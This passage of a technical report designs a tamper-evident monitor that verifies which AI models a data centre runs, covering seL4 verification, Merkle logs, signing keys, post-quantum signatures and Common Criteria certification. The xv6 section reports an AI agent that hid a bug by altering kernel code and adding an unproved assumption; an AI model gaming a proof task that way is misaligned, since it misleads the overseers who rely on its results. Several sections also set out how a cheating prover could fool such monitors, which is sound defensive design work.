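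| Compare the re-run answer with the recorded one | Trusted | Pass a false log entry |
| Check that both parties have signed a program before loading it | Trusted | Load a program that one side has never seen |
| Release the verdict | Trusted | Leak secrets or report a false yes |
| Sort the traffic into questions and answers | Untrusted | Cause a false alarm |
| Re-run the model | Untrusted | Cause a false alarm |

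The last two rows hold only if the trusted part checks what the untrusted machine returns. The untrusted machine doesn't have the recorded answer and receives only weights that the trusted part has already hashed, so it could reproduce an unapproved model's answer only from its own hidden copy of that model. Sorting the traffic needs more care, because a hostile program could point to a harmless question and answer and skip the suspicious ones. The trusted part should therefore itself copy the indicated bytes out of the hashed traffic and check that no bytes are left over.

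### How researchers proved seL4 correct

The kernel that runs the trusted programs has full control of the machine, so it needs a proof too. According to slides by Heiser (2022), researchers at Australia's NICTA research centre developed the seL4 kernel between 2005 and 2009 and proved its code correct, the first such proof for an operating system kernel. They kept the kernel small by moving file systems, network software and almost all device drivers into ordinary programs outside it.

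Klein and his colleagues (2009) described the kernel at three levels of detail. The levels differ, for example, in how they describe the kernel's choice of which program thread to run next.

1. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines long, describes what the kernel does. Here it may pick any thread that is ready to run.
2. The executable specification, 13,000 lines long, describes how. The kernel searches its queues from the highest priority down and takes the first thread that is ready.
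3. The C program, 8,700 lines long, carries out the same search with arrays and memory addresses.

The proof shows that each level does only what the level above allows. Suppose the C program is in state s, which matches state σ of the specification. The researchers proved that for every state s′ the program can reach in one step, the specification can reach a matching state σ′. Since the new states also match, the argument applies to the next step, and so to runs of any length. They proved this between the C program and the executable specification, and between the executable and abstract specifications, so the C program meets the abstract one.

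The proof covers anything user programs might do, including attack the kernel. So if the proof's assumptions hold, no malformed request can make the kernel crash, loop forever or read memory through an invalid address. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts that remain true whatever the kernel does, such as that it never reuses a block of memory while something still refers to it.

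The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, of which nine went into reusable tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before the main verification work on it began, and verification found another 144. Heiser (2009, slides) also reports about 150 faults in the design and 150 in the specification.

Changes also took a lot of work. Adding one simple function took a day of programming and less than a week of proof work, but re-verifying the software after adding a set of larger features took 1.5 to 2 person-years.

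The seL4 team later proved that the kernel enforces integrity and confidentiality between the programs running on it. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced that the company Proofcraft had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. The proofs still cover only a single processor core. That would be a serious limit for a cloud server, but the monitor's trusted part could run on one core.

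The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people still have to take on trust: that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of handwritten assembly (on Arm) are correct, that about 1,200 lines of start-up code put the kernel into the right initial state, and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. The last assumption matters for the monitor because network cards and accelerators write to memory directly. Either their drivers need proofs of their own, or a hardware filter has to confine the devices to agreed areas of memory.

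### Kernels, compilers and processors that remove whole classes of error

A separation kernel divides one computer into compartments that can exchange data only through channels fixed in advance. seL4 can do this. In the example monitor, the network driver, the comparison program and the signing key could each have a compartment. An attacker who took over the driver could garble or withhold data but could not read the key. Most driver bugs could then no longer produce a false yes. Without a proof, the kernel remains a risk. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on small kernels, including INTEGRITY, a version of which earned a very high security certificate in 2008.

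The programs inside the compartments can also be small. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has an Ethernet driver of 569 lines, written by a second-year student. The Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. Most parts of an example LionsOS system have fewer than 500 lines, and Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027. Accelerator drivers are much harder. Dalrymple (2025) writes in *flexHEG* that adding NVIDIA's drivers to seL4 and verifying them would take a great deal of labour. The split design avoids this work by leaving those drivers on the untrusted machine.

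A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a processor runs, and a bug in it can make a correct program misbehave. A verified compiler comes with a proof that it preserves the meaning of every program it translates. Xavier Leroy's CompCert, a compiler for C, is the best-known example. The seL4 team kept GCC, an ordinary compiler, and built a tool that proves after each translation that the compiled file does what the C code does. Either method complements reproducible builds, which don't expose a bug in a compiler that both parties use.

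CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, protects against faulty memory access in code that nobody has proved correct. C programs find data through pointers, which are plain memory addresses, and a programming mistake can move a pointer past the end of its data. CHERI attaches limits and permissions to each pointer, and the processor stops the program if it violates them. A hidden marker prevents software from forging a pointer. If an attacker sent a malformed packet to the monitor's sorting program, the program would stop instead of giving the attacker control, and the day's report would be "no result". CHERI can't detect a mistake in the program's logic, such as comparing a model with last year's approved list.

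### What happened when hackers attacked

The best-known test of such software comes from HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that ended in 2017. Its researchers rebuilt the onboard software of Boeing's unmanned helicopter Little Bird, using seL4 to separate the parts. In the 2015 test, the attackers had about six weeks and started with control of the compartment that ran the camera. They tried to reach the flight controls but could not break out of the compartment or disturb the flight. Heiser also reports that at the 2021 DEF CON security conference, DARPA invited hackers to steal a drone protected by seL4, and that nobody compromised the system.

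Dalrymple concludes from HACMS that software without exploitable bugs is possible, and that in software "the defender just wins" when both sides reach the limit of their abilities. He leaves out supply-chain, electromagnetic and physical attacks. The tests support him on isolation, since attackers who already controlled one compartment got no further. They are weaker evidence about attacks by a state that has years to prepare and can physically open the server.

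### Where a proof stops

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Suppose the monitor's designers specified that if the monitor reports yes, every record it checked came from an approved model. A monitor that checked no records would meet this specification, so a prover could get a yes every day by cutting the cable. The designers would have to add that the monitor checked all the records the verifier had requested. Even then, a monitor that never reported anything would pass, because the specification restricts what the monitor may report but does not require it to report.

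These mistakes also occur in careful work. M. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT used AI agents to prove a small operating system kernel correct. Late in the project they learned that their theorem about surviving power cuts was empty, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that they had not read in full. The same error in a proof about a monitor could have hidden the loss of a log.

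A program may take slightly longer to process some secrets than others, and another program on the same processor can measure the difference. The seL4 confidentiality proof does not cover this timing channel. Sison (2026) describes work to extend the proof and reports that this is feasible when the processor has dedicated instructions for clearing its caches, the fast memory where traces of a program's activity remain. On older hardware, software has to overwrite the caches instead. Sison and his colleagues could not verify this method without an accurate model of which data every cache discards. The monitor can reduce the problem by keeping the signing key off any processor that runs untrusted code and by releasing reports on a fixed schedule.

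A proof about software holds only if the hardware behaves as specified. Heiser gives Rowhammer as an example of how this can fail. The attack reads the same memory so often that neighbouring bits flip.

### What AI agents can now prove

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the best documented case of AI-written proofs for an operating system. The system is xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code that nobody had designed for verification. It runs on several processor cores at once, which seL4's proofs don't yet cover. Anthropic's Claude Code agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of proof in 102 days, and a proof checker accepted the final theorem. The theorem covers the compiled binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

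The work also uncovered 13 bugs. Ten were in the kernel, one was in a search program that comes with it, and two were in the formal description of the processor or its translation. One kernel bug could make the kernel lose track of a file's storage when two programs acted at nearly the same moment, so testing would rarely reveal it.

The researchers wrote 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words in all, and chose the main abstractions themselves because the agents were bad at choosing them. Some agents got stuck repeating themselves for days. One agent that was asked to prove a faulty function correct did not notice the bug. It changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption that hid the bug. The researchers could find such assumptions because the checker can list them. Their theorem covers less than the seL4 proofs, because it does not show that one program can't learn another's secrets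 or that the system keeps making progress.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that an agent proved every targeted statement in expert-written collections of proofs, without expert intervention and with up to thirty attempts per statement. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. GPT-4 had proved about 20% of a different set of seL4 theorems. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes how one researcher directed agents for five weeks on work ranging from application code through a verified compiler to a processor design that was sent to a chip factory.

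Some of the monitor's cryptographic code needs no new proof, because Python's standard library already includes hash functions with machine-checked proofs from the HACL* project. But the proof must cover the way the monitor calls the code. *Pre-QED* (2026) warns that a theorem may cover only one sequence of calls to a library, while the label "verified" suggests that it covers them all. For example, a hash function proved for complete files might fail when a network tap feeds it data in pieces. *Pre-QED* proposes proving a library correct for every sequence of calls that its rules allow.

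When proofs take little effort to produce, the main risk is therefore in how the theorems are worded. If the same agent writes the theorem and its proof, people have to trust the agent. *LARK* (2026), a system for checking AI-written accelerator programs, avoids this by finalizing the theorem before any agent sees the program, so an agent's mistake can only make the proof fail. The monitor's two parties should likewise write and sign the specification before either side's agents begin.

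### What AI agents can now break

AI has also made it easier to find flaws in software that nobody has proved correct. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that OpenAI's model o3 had found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. When he tested the model on a similar known flaw, it found that flaw in 8 of 100 runs and raised false alarms in 28. The company AISLE used AI to find all 12 flaws fixed in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library.

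An attacker can tolerate many false alarms because one real flaw is enough. This strengthens the case for the split design, since the monitor's designers should now expect the prover to find flaws in the large untrusted part. It also weakens the case for relying on manual review of the trusted part, even if that part is small.

### The cost of a verified monitor

Heiser's 2009 slides give the cost of the seL4 project as $6 million for 25 person-years, or $240,000 per person-year. At that rate, the 11 person-years spent on the proof of seL4 itself would cost $2.6 million, most of the example monitor's budget. A proof on that scale would have been unaffordable unless many data centres shared the cost.

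Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions and also paid for rented computers. If both had worked on nothing else for the 102 days, their time would have cost about $135,000 at the same rate. A trusted part of about 5,000 lines would probably need a similar effort, although it would also need the confidentiality proof that xv6 lacks. A reasonable guess for its cost is a few hundred thousand dollars, assuming a team with comparable expertise, which few organisations have.

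Updates also take less work. The xv6 team moved its proof to a new version of the kernel 26 times. The typical update took an agent 35 minutes, and the slowest took 12.2 hours. The monitor's rules allow ten days a year without a result, so even the slowest update would leave most of that time for testing and installing a fix.

Cost comparisons with the traditional route to high assurance are less reliable. Klein and his colleagues used a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a high-level certificate, or $87 million for seL4, while their research group, Trustworthy Systems, uses $1,000 per line on its website, or $8.7 million.

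Rival states don't have to trust the people or AI models that wrote the proof, because each state can run the proof checker on its own computers. Checking everything in the xv6 project takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. An AI agent has also translated the proof from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean, so two states could use different checkers.

Engineers from both states would still have to read the theorem and go through the definitions behind it line by line. For the xv6 theorem about the console, those definitions take up 4,627 lines, and the official description of the processor adds about 21,000 more. Together that is nearly four times as long as the kernel. The processor description needs checking only once for all the programs that use the same design, but it can be wrong. The researchers ran 77 tests comparing their model of the machine with an emulator, a real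 board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. The engineers would have to repeat such tests on the monitor's own hardware.

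## Protecting links, keys, logs and commands

Even a program with a perfect proof must send its results to the verifier. The results travel through the prover's building and then over a long-distance line, and the approved list and any orders come back the same way. Someone along the route could drop a message, resend an old one or sign a false one with a stolen key.

### A log that reveals changes

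If the example data centre serves 850 million requests a day and the taps send one 32-byte hash for each, the verifier has to store about 27 gigabytes a day. A Merkle tree lets it store a single hash instead.

| Level | Hashes | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 | One log entry each |
| Second | h12, h34, h56, h78 | Two neighbouring hashes below, such as h1 and h2 for h12 |
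| Third | h1234, h5678 | Two neighbouring hashes below |
| Top | The root | h1234 and h5678 |

The verifier stores the root. A month later it asks to see entry 3, and the prover brings the entry and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678 into the sealed room. The verifier's computer there makes four calculations.

1. It hashes entry 3, which gives h3.
2. It hashes h3 with h4, which gives h34.
3. It hashes h12 with h34, which gives h1234.
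4. It hashes h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the stored root.

If the two match, the log contained exactly this entry when the verifier received the root. The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles in length, so 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, are enough for a log of 850 million entries.

The verifier can also check that the prover has only added to the log. Suppose the verifier received the root h1234 when the log had four entries. When the log reaches eight entries, the prover supplies h5678, and the verifier checks that h1234 and h5678 together give the new root. Most logs have a length that isn't a power of two, so their entries form several complete trees. Eleven entries, for example, form trees of eight, two and one, and the root covers the tops of all three. Engineers call this structure a Merkle mountain range. Cankaya suggests that the taps could sign its roots,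 so that the prover can't drop records on their way to the verifier.

A cheater who has stolen the signing key could still keep two logs. Suppose entry 6 records the unapproved model B. The cheater sends the true log to a third party and a copy with entry 6 changed to "model A" to the verifier. Each log passes every check above. But the false entry changes h6, and therefore h56, h5678 and the root. When the verifier and the third party compare their signed roots for the eight-entry log, they find two different roots with valid signatures from the same key. An honest signer never produces such a pair, so they can show the two roots to anyone as evidence. They can then compare the hashes level by level and find the disputed entry in three steps.

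This works only if they make the comparison over a channel that the cheater doesn't control. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

### Sending the verdict

Suppose a signing module collects the hashes from all 40 taps and signs a new root and the number of entries every minute. A missing minute is immediately noticeable, and a missing entry makes the signed count differ from the number of entries in the prover's copy. The prover could also record a genuine daily "yes" verdict and resend it on a day when the verdict should be "no", so each verdict should include the date, the latest root and the hash of the approved list.

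Many signature methods include a random number in each signature, and a malicious device could hide a message in that number. The signing module should therefore receive only hashes and verdicts, so it has no weights or customer data to leak.

The computers in the sealed room may also disagree, and Cankaya has not settled which channel for raising an alarm about this would be secure enough against a state. A regular signal is safer than an alarm, because an attacker can suppress an alarm by cutting the cable. If the signal stops, the verifier records "no result".

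### Making and holding the keys

The monitor needs several kinds of key, and the damage from a theft depends on which one the thief gets.

| Key | Origin | Who can use it | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log key | The signing module, after installation | The module alone | Sign a false log |
| Verdict keys | One module for each computer in the sealed room | Each module | Forge one of the three signatures on a verdict |
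| Order keys | Each party's own secure building | Two officials together | Add one party's signature to an order |
| Recovery keys | The same, but kept in a different vault | Two other officials | Replace that party's order key |
| Link keys | The encryption devices, new for each session | The devices at both ends | Read that session's traffic |

Thiergart and colleagues want manufacturers to embed identity keys in accelerators during production. Such a key is hard to change, but the supplier may have kept a copy. The module should therefore generate the log key only when both parties are present. It generates a random number, each party adds one from its own generator, and the module hashes all three together to make the private key. Each party enters its number out of the other's sight. Someone who had tampered with the module's generator would still need the other two numbers to predict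 the key. The module then displays the public key, and both parties sign a certificate that names the module and gives an expiry date.

The internet's domain name system has a similar ceremony. Its master signing key is held in devices at two sites in the United States, and at least three of seven trusted volunteers must attend before staff can use a device. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed one of these ceremonies by several days, so the parties to a monitor should plan for ordinary failures as well as attacks.

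### Orders that need several signatures

Both parties to the example monitor must sign any change to the approved list. Larger groups need a threshold, like the one Petrie and Aarne propose for firmware updates. If three of five members must sign, any three can force an order through or block it.

Setting the signature threshold for a stop order is harder, because a high threshold delays a justified stop and a low one makes a malicious stop easier. A time limit helps by limiting the damage from a stop that few people have signed. Two signatures out of five might stop a data centre for 24 hours, while a longer stop would take four. If the accelerators last five years, leaving the $300 million of hardware idle for a day wastes about $164,000, which is a tolerable loss for a mistake. The example monitor can't stop anything, so its verifier would send a signed demand to the prover's managers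 and check the next day's log to see whether they had complied.

Every order also needs a serial number. Suppose the parties approve model C in March and withdraw it in June. Without serial numbers, somebody who recorded the March order could send it again in July, and the monitor would accept it because its signatures are genuine. The monitor can prevent this by rejecting any order with a number lower than the last one it accepted.

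The members can sign separately, and the device counts the valid signatures. Threshold cryptography instead lets them produce one joint signature without assembling the private key. This saves space, but the joint signature may not reveal who signed. The technology is also less settled, and NIST, the US standards agency, scheduled another round of preview talks on it for autumn 2026. Separate signatures suit a monitor that receives only a few orders a year.

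### Replacing a key

A lost key is mostly an inconvenience. If the signing module breaks, the parties install another, make a new key together and put the last root of the old log into the first entry of the new log, so the history continues.

A stolen key is worse because the parties may not know when it was stolen. The verifier has to doubt everything the key has signed since the parties last had good reason to think it was safe. But the thief can't change the roots the verifier already holds, so earlier entries remain fixed. The verifier can re-run more samples of the jobs from the doubtful period. The parties then use both their recovery keys to sign a cancellation notice, which makes every device reject the stolen key. Changing the log key every week and deleting the old one would limit what a thief could forge.

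Order keys also need to be replaced promptly when they are lost. If a group of five requires three signatures and two members lose their keys, the other three must all agree on every decision, including how to replace the lost keys.

### Commercial or government encryption

An inline encryptor is a device that encrypts all traffic on a cable. For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require at least two in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's firmware doesn't expose the data. Each needs a FIPS 140-3 certificate at level 3 or above. US government bodies and their contractors can also obtain Type 1 equipment, which the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies for classified information. Thiergart and colleagues consider Type 1 a higher standard and suggest it may be preferable if the government cooperates. Their draft leaves open whether the commercial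 products are good enough against the most capable states.

It also leaves open whether any number of encryptors can secure a long-distance line against such states. The draft therefore forbids direct network links between the zones that hold a developer's most sensitive weights. People have to carry large transfers between these zones on encrypted drives.

The example monitor needs less assurance from its encryptors, because its line carries only roots and verdicts. Someone who broke both encryptors would learn whether the data centre had passed, which could embarrass the prover, but couldn't forge a verdict without the signing keys. For a domestic regulator, two commercial encryptors are probably enough. They should come after the point where the prover checks outgoing data, since the prover can't inspect encrypted data.

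Rival states won't want to share their best encryption equipment. Cankaya raises the possibility of putting a representative of the verifier in or beside the data centre. The signed roots would then travel a short distance to the representative over a guarded cable, and the verifier would own the equipment at both ends of the long-distance line. It could use government-grade encryption on that line without showing it to the prover.

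Thiergart and colleagues also propose a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, which suits the monitor because it sends little data. Sending a root every minute takes about 50 megabytes a day, even with the largest signatures discussed below. A line limited to 10 kilobits a second can carry that, but a thief would need 25 years to send a one-terabyte model through it. Encryptors of this kind cut the connection when they fail, so the monitor needs a spare pair to stay within its allowance of ten days a year without a result.

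### Post-quantum algorithms after November 2026

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most equipment uses for signatures and for agreeing on link keys. Nobody has built one, but eavesdroppers can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once one exists. This matters little if the traffic contains only hashes. Forged signatures are a bigger problem, because a monitor installed today may still be running when such a computer arrives.

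In 2024 NIST published three replacements: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of problems about structured lattices, which are many-dimensional grids with a regular pattern that keeps the keys small. SLH-DSA depends only on the security of hash functions.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed the result the same day. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) gives the panel's reasoning. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would come nowhere near breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and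 ML-DSA, and older attacks take less computation. The new algorithm gains an advantage only as each block of the lattice gets larger, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size at 256 and gain strength by using more blocks.

The panel expects improvements to the attack soon, but it is not yet known whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the real standards. IT-Administrator also mentions separate attacks that need no quantum computer and take slightly less than exponential time. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held conjecture about how hard certain problems are. According to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), Anthropic itself said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

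The panel advised continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining methods that depend on different mathematics. On 3 December NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its standards. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that the agency will also retire the older algorithms sooner than planned, though it gave no new dates. NIST's October plan, described in MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, was to discourage them after 2030 and disallow them after 2035.

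The example monitor signs so little that, as a precaution, it could sign every root with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and the verifier would accept only roots with two valid signatures. At the highest security level, the two signatures together take about 34 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. SLH-DSA adds no new mathematical assumption, because the log would already be worthless if its hash function failed.

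The two ends of a link could agree on one secret with ML-KEM and another with a method based on different mathematics, then hash the two together to make the link key. An eavesdropper would have to break both methods to learn the key. *PQC Dialogue with Government Stakeholders*, a set of notes from a meeting of government agencies, records that Germany's cybersecurity agency recommends such combinations for lattice methods, and recommends FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, for more conservative uses. FrodoKEM's messages are about 15 times as large as ML-KEM's, but that hardly matters on this link.

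Devices designed before 2014 may still rely on 1024-bit RSA keys, so they need attention sooner. NIST stopped allowing US federal agencies to create signatures with these keys after 2013. If a door controller or server component in the data centre still accepts updates signed with such keys, the parties should replace it or assume that an attacker can alter its software.

### Hardware that outlives its algorithms

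An algorithm can fail before the equipment that uses it wears out. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the only loss was a candidate scheme, but a system with HAWK built permanently into its chips would have been left with a weakened scheme it could not replace.

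Ansari proposes controlling AI chips by scattering up to 10,000 small security blocks across an accelerator, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Every block would have circuits for checking licences with ECDSA, an older elliptic-curve signature algorithm, using public keys that the factory writes permanently into the chip. Storing even the smallest type of ML-DSA signature in on-chip memory would take about 116,000 transistors, nearly three times the maximum for a whole block. A different circuit might process the signature in pieces, but a software update could not add that circuit to a finished chip.

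The NSA gave similar advice on 2 December. It warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update later, and asked buyers to leave spare memory and processing power for new algorithms (MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*). *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers*, from the internet standards body IETF, adds that the change may require significant redesign of protocols. For instance, a message format with 64 bytes for a signature can't hold a 30-kilobyte one.

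This is a reason to keep the monitor's long-lived parts simple. The taps are fixed circuits that only hash, and the known quantum attacks do much less damage to hash functions than to RSA. Signing should happen in a separate module that the parties can swap. The module should hold the public keys for two unrelated signature methods in permanent memory and install an update only if both signatures are valid. If cryptographers break one method, the other still protects the update that replaces it. That update must also make the module permanently reject the broken method, or an attacker could ask the module to use it.

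### How the overseers talk to each other

After a failed check, the verifier's analysts may need to describe a suspicious record, the prover's engineers may need to explain a fault without revealing how their model works, and diplomats may need to settle the matter before it becomes public. These communications are more sensitive than the log and could still be embarrassing in 20 years.

Messaging apps such as Signal encrypt messages from one phone to another, but spyware on either phone can still read the screen. The phones and their operating systems come from a few companies, which are subject to the laws of a few states and can install updates. The apps also can't ensure that the right people are in the conversation. In March 2025, senior US officials accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group where they discussed air strikes on Yemen, even though the encryption was working. Governments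 have more secure equipment, but they can't give it to a rival.

The Trustless Computing Certification Body Initiative (2024), a campaign for a new intergovernmental body, argues that this leaves leaders and diplomats dependent on meeting in person. It proposes Seevik Net, a separate device 2 millimetres thick that officials would carry in a wallet or on the back of a phone. Several states would share control of its design, supply chain and certification. The Initiative has built a proof of concept but acknowledges that states have been hesitant. Since 2023 it has prioritised control systems for AI instead.

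The Initiative's plan for lawful access would be hard for rival states to accept. Authorised people could open the communications through a procedure they have to attend in person, because the Initiative argues that such strong security would otherwise endanger public safety. That may be right for a product on general sale, but two governments negotiating over a failed inspection would gain nothing from letting others read their messages, and the access procedure would be an obvious target for spies.

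They could use a much simpler method, the one-time tape, which holds a random key as long as the message. Washington and Moscow used such tapes with commercially available Norwegian cipher machines when they set up their hotline in 1963. Each side made the tapes for its own messages and delivered copies through its embassy. Neither had to reveal its own cipher technology, and no advance in mathematics or quantum computing can break a message encrypted with a truly random key that nobody else has copied and that is never reused.

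A modern version could use two identical drives filled with random data. One terabyte would encrypt 50 megabytes a day for about 55 years, enough for both the monitor's own line and the officials' messages. Encryption alone doesn't reveal tampering, so each message would also need an authentication code made from more of the random data. Each side would have to guard its drive, use it only on a dedicated computer that never connects to anything else, and erase each part of the data after use.

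## Getting a certificate under today's schemes

The two parties to the example monitor can examine its design, proofs and keys themselves. A court or a third state that has to accept the monitor's answers usually can't, and would probably ask for a certificate. The main international standard for security certificates is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408). Under it, an accredited laboratory evaluates a product against written requirements, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. Patel (2026) describes the process in *SoK*, drawing on experience as a laboratory evaluator of network and server products in the United States.

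### One evaluation, from start to finish

Suppose a company builds the small trusted computer for the sealed room and wants a certificate for it.

1. Protection profile: a government or an industry group lists the security requirements for a whole category of products, such as firewalls. The company looks for a profile that fits.
2. Security target: the company specifies which part of the product it wants evaluated, which threats that part resists, what it assumes about the surroundings and which requirements it meets. The laboratory examines the product against this document and nothing else.
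3. Assurance level: the company chooses how much evidence the laboratory will demand, unless the profile has already fixed it.
4. Testing: the laboratory sets up the product by following the company's own manual, runs the tests, searches for known vulnerabilities and tries to break in.
5. Report: the laboratory records the evidence for every verdict in a technical report. The certification body reads it, but the public doesn't.
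6. Certificate: the certification body publishes the certificate, the security target and a shorter report.
7. Maintenance: the company reports later changes. The body can extend the certificate to a new version after minor changes, but major ones need a new evaluation.

Many evaluations stall on mundane mistakes. Patel describes security targets that list twelve encryption options for a device that offers nine, often because somebody copied the text from an older product. Some manuals give instructions that leave the evaluator stuck and needing to do a factory reset, and some devices lose a security setting when they restart. These details matter because the certificate covers only one version of the product, in the configuration the laboratory tested.

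Much of the work is provoking failures, which would be difficult with a monitor. The laboratory would have to confirm that a broken tap leads to "no result", that the monitor rejects an order with an old serial number, and that the signing module wipes its key when somebody opens it. Patel says that evaluators sometimes need a special build of the product to cause a failure, so they test something slightly different from what the company sells. The evidence can also be thin. For example, when a device refuses a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the connection closed but not why. The monitor's designers should therefore build in a way to trigger each failure and record its cause. The trigger should require both parties' signatures, or an attacker could use it.

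Evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The sealed room holds three computers from different suppliers, so each needs its own evaluation. At $300,000 each, the evaluations would use $900,000 of the monitor's $3 million budget.

### Seven levels and a separate scale for attackers

The traditional evaluation assurance levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7. Each level adds to the evidence required at the one below and sets a minimum resistance to attack, rated from 1 to 5 on a separate scale called AVA_VAN.

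| Level | What the laboratory examines in addition | AVA_VAN |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product's behaviour, compared with its description | 1 |
| EAL2 | The basic design and the developer's own tests | 2 |
| EAL3 | More of the design, fuller tests and the security of the development site | 2 |
| EAL4 | The detailed design and source code | 3 |
| EAL5 | A design in a structured, semi-formal notation | 4 |
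| EAL6 | A mathematical model of the security policy | 5 |
| EAL7 | A mathematical specification and high-level design; the laboratory repeats all the developer's tests | 5 |

A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the company has added some requirements from higher levels. Even the highest levels, up to EAL7, require formal verification of the specification but not of the program itself, a criticism that *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites from earlier work. The proof of seL4's C code therefore goes further than EAL7 requires.

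The handbook for evaluators, the Common Evaluation Methodology, gives every attack a score by adding points for what the attacker needs.

| What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 7 for up to two months, 10 for up to three months, 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layperson, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted documents, 11 for the most closely held secrets |
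| Access to the product | 0 if unlimited, 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 9 for several kinds of custom-built equipment |

A product fails if the laboratory finds a workable attack that scores below 10 points at AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2, 14 at level 3, 20 at level 4 or 25 at level 5. Laboratories score attacks on smart cards using a separate table based on the same principle.

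Suppose the prover attacks the monitor's signing module, to which it has unlimited access (0 points). The attack requires experts in several fields (8), restricted documents (3), specialised equipment (4) and two months (7), for a total of 22. A module with this weakness could pass at AVA_VAN.4 but not at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level. If the attack took three months, it would score 25, and the module could pass at AVA_VAN.5 despite the weakness.

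The AVA_VAN levels therefore stop well below the attacks a state can mount. An attack that takes experts in several fields more than six months scores at least 27, so no level requires a product to withstand it. But even the domestic version of the monitor has to withstand RAND's OC4 attackers, who have a year to work on an attack.

The level also means little without the security target. Janovsky and colleagues mention a version of Windows that was certified at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. The security target for a network camera assumed that no attacker could connect a device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface. The separation kernel INTEGRITY-178B reached EAL6+ in 2008 with far more formal evidence, but that certificate covered one version on one processor board. Intel and AMD exclude physical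 attacks, which would appear in a security target as an assumption that nobody hostile can open the server.

### A security target for the example monitor

Patel advises companies to include only components they can produce evidence for. For the monitor, that means including the trusted computer in the sealed room and its signing module, and leaving out the taps, the machines that re-run models and the data centre's own servers. A short security target might contain the following.

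- Product: Sealed-Room Monitor 1.0, consisting of the trusted program, the seL4 kernel, the processor board and the signing module.
- Protection profile: none, since there seems to be no profile for oversight systems.
- What it protects: the log, the approved list, the signing key, and any model weights and customer data that pass through.
- Threats: the prover supplies false records or opens the case to extract the key; a dishonest verifier uses the monitor to smuggle out secrets; somebody resends an old verdict or order; an AI agent on the prover's servers sends malformed data to take control.
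- Assumptions: the taps cover every link they should and hash the traffic correctly; the list of accelerators is complete; both parties guard the room; each keeps its own order key safe.
- Assurance: EAL6, which includes AVA_VAN.5.

The security functions follow from the requirement list. The codes are the standard's names for families of requirements.

| Requirement | What the product does | Family |
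|---|---|---|
| Report, disputes | Signs each answer so that a third party can check where it came from | FCO_NRO |
| Accuracy | Records every check and reveals later changes to the record | FAU_GEN, FAU_STG |
| Adherence | Accepts a new approved list only with both parties' signatures and a higher serial number | FMT_MTD, FPT_RPL |
| Confidentiality, no control | Lets out only the answer and hashes, and has no connection to the accelerators | FDP_IFC, FDP_IFF |
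| Availability | Gives "no result" after any fault | FPT_FLS |
| Adversaries | Wipes the signing key when somebody opens the case | FPT_PHP |

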